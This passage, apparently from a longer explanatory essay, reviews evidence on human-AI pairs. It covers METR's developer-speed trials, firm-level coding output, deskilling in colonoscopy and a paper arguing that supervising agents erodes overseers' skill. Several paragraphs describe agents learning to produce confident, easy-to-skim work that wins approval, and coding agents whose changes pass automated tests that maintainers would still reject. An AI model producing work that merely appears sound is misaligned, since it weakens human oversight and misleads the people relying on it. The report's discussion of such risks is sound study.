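Speed is another measure of whether a pair does better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, timed experienced open-source software developers working with and without AI between February and June 2025. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, so by this measure the pairs didn't even achieve augmentation. The developers had expected AI to make them faster.

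METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. These are the estimated effects of allowing AI:

| Developers | Change in time per task | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

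Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why METR considers the second trial unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial thus missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people further. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

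METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot trial from November 2026, avoided the problem of people choosing their own tasks. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models. People with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Both groups used AI, so the result shows how much a better model helps, not how much faster people are with AI than without it.

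Faster coding also doesn't guarantee that a company produces much more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made coding more productive, but output didn't rise as much, because people still had to review the code. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Much of this extra work fell on people other than the developer, so looking only at a developer and an agent would miss it.

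### What happens to the person's skill

Most of these experiments are too short to show how working with AI changes people. In the clerk's case, the pair could reach 95 because she was right about ten claims that the system got wrong. If she gets out of practice and is right about only five of them, the pair's best possible score falls to 90, even if the system stays the same.

There is some evidence of such a loss in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4%.

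The study compared two periods and had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so differences in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. It measured how well doctors found growths by themselves, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes, and it can't show whether the loss was permanent.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents cause a similar problem, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Like Bainbridge's plant operators, an agent's users get out of practice, in their case at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives. Newcomers may never learn these skills.

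Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves work because it sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers train the agent on such approvals, it learns to produce more such work, and users check even less. The loop is plausible, since training rewards whatever the developers measure, but the paper presents it as a risk and doesn't demonstrate it in a working system.

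The broader claim also goes beyond the direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about earlier automation, studies of people using chatbots, and developers' own accounts. For example, they cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But thinking less during an assisted task doesn't necessarily mean a lasting loss of skill. Testing the claim properly would require following people for months as they supervise agents, and regularly measuring how well they work alone and how many of the agents' errors they catch.

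Some of the paper's proposed remedies would help with such measurements. Organisations could have people regularly do the task without AI, or record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the overseer finds them, which would reveal a decline before a real error caused harm. But as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results to judge performance.

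### Should collaboration be the goal?

Some arguments for collaboration don't depend on whether human-AI pairs get better results. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that machines built to imitate people tend to replace them, and that workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power. If machines instead help people do things that neither could do before, people remain necessary and can claim a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson thought that developers, businesses and governments all had too strong an incentive to choose replacement.

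One objection is that keeping people involved can harm others. If an AI alone detects a disease more reliably than a doctor and an AI together, involving the doctor means more missed diagnoses, and taxes or other policies might be a better way to share the gains from AI. Brynjolfsson's supporters can answer that developers choose which machines to build, so tests of existing machines don't show what ones designed to extend people's abilities could achieve.

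Shneiderman, who defended direct manipulation in the 1997 debate, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that a system can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when, and can look at the picture straight away. Such immediate feedback is much harder to arrange for an agent that takes hundreds of actions out of sight, as the experiments on displays found.

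Others favour a narrower role for people, who would set the goals and limits and leave the steps to the machine. They can point to the hotel reviews and the venture forecasts, where adding human judgement to the AI's lowered accuracy or did not improve it. Many users of coding agents already work roughly this way, making most of the planning decisions but few of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The better results of pairs that split the work also fit this view, but there is little direct evidence. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues included only three experiments in which researchers assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Those pairs did somewhat better than the better partner alone (g = 0.22), but the difference could be due to chance.

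Mitchell and colleagues would object that nobody can list every possible failure of a flexible agent in advance, so people have to judge some of its actions while it works. Someone who never carries out the steps may also lose the domain knowledge needed to set sensible limits. They consider whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and answer that authorising an agent's actions demands much more attention than evaluating search results. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often, which suggests that people do adapt to some extent, though perhaps without catching more errors.

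The paper also makes some recommendations that supporters of a narrower role share. It proposes limits on what an agent may do without approval, automatic checks for matters that need no human judgement, and reviews of whole batches of related actions. All three would reduce the number of decisions people make. The two sides disagree more about unaided practice, which Mitchell and colleagues consider necessary for good oversight. Someone who expects the AI to stay ahead and rarely need correction may see it as a waste of time.

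How much people should do also depends on how good the AI is alone, and benchmarks can be misleading about that. According to Zhu and colleagues, coding agents' success on one well-known benchmark rose from about 20% to over 90% within eighteen months. Yet the software projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' changes that pass such tests. An experiment that scored coding agents only by automatic tests could therefore make human reviewers appear to add nothing, even if they were rejecting half of the changes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.
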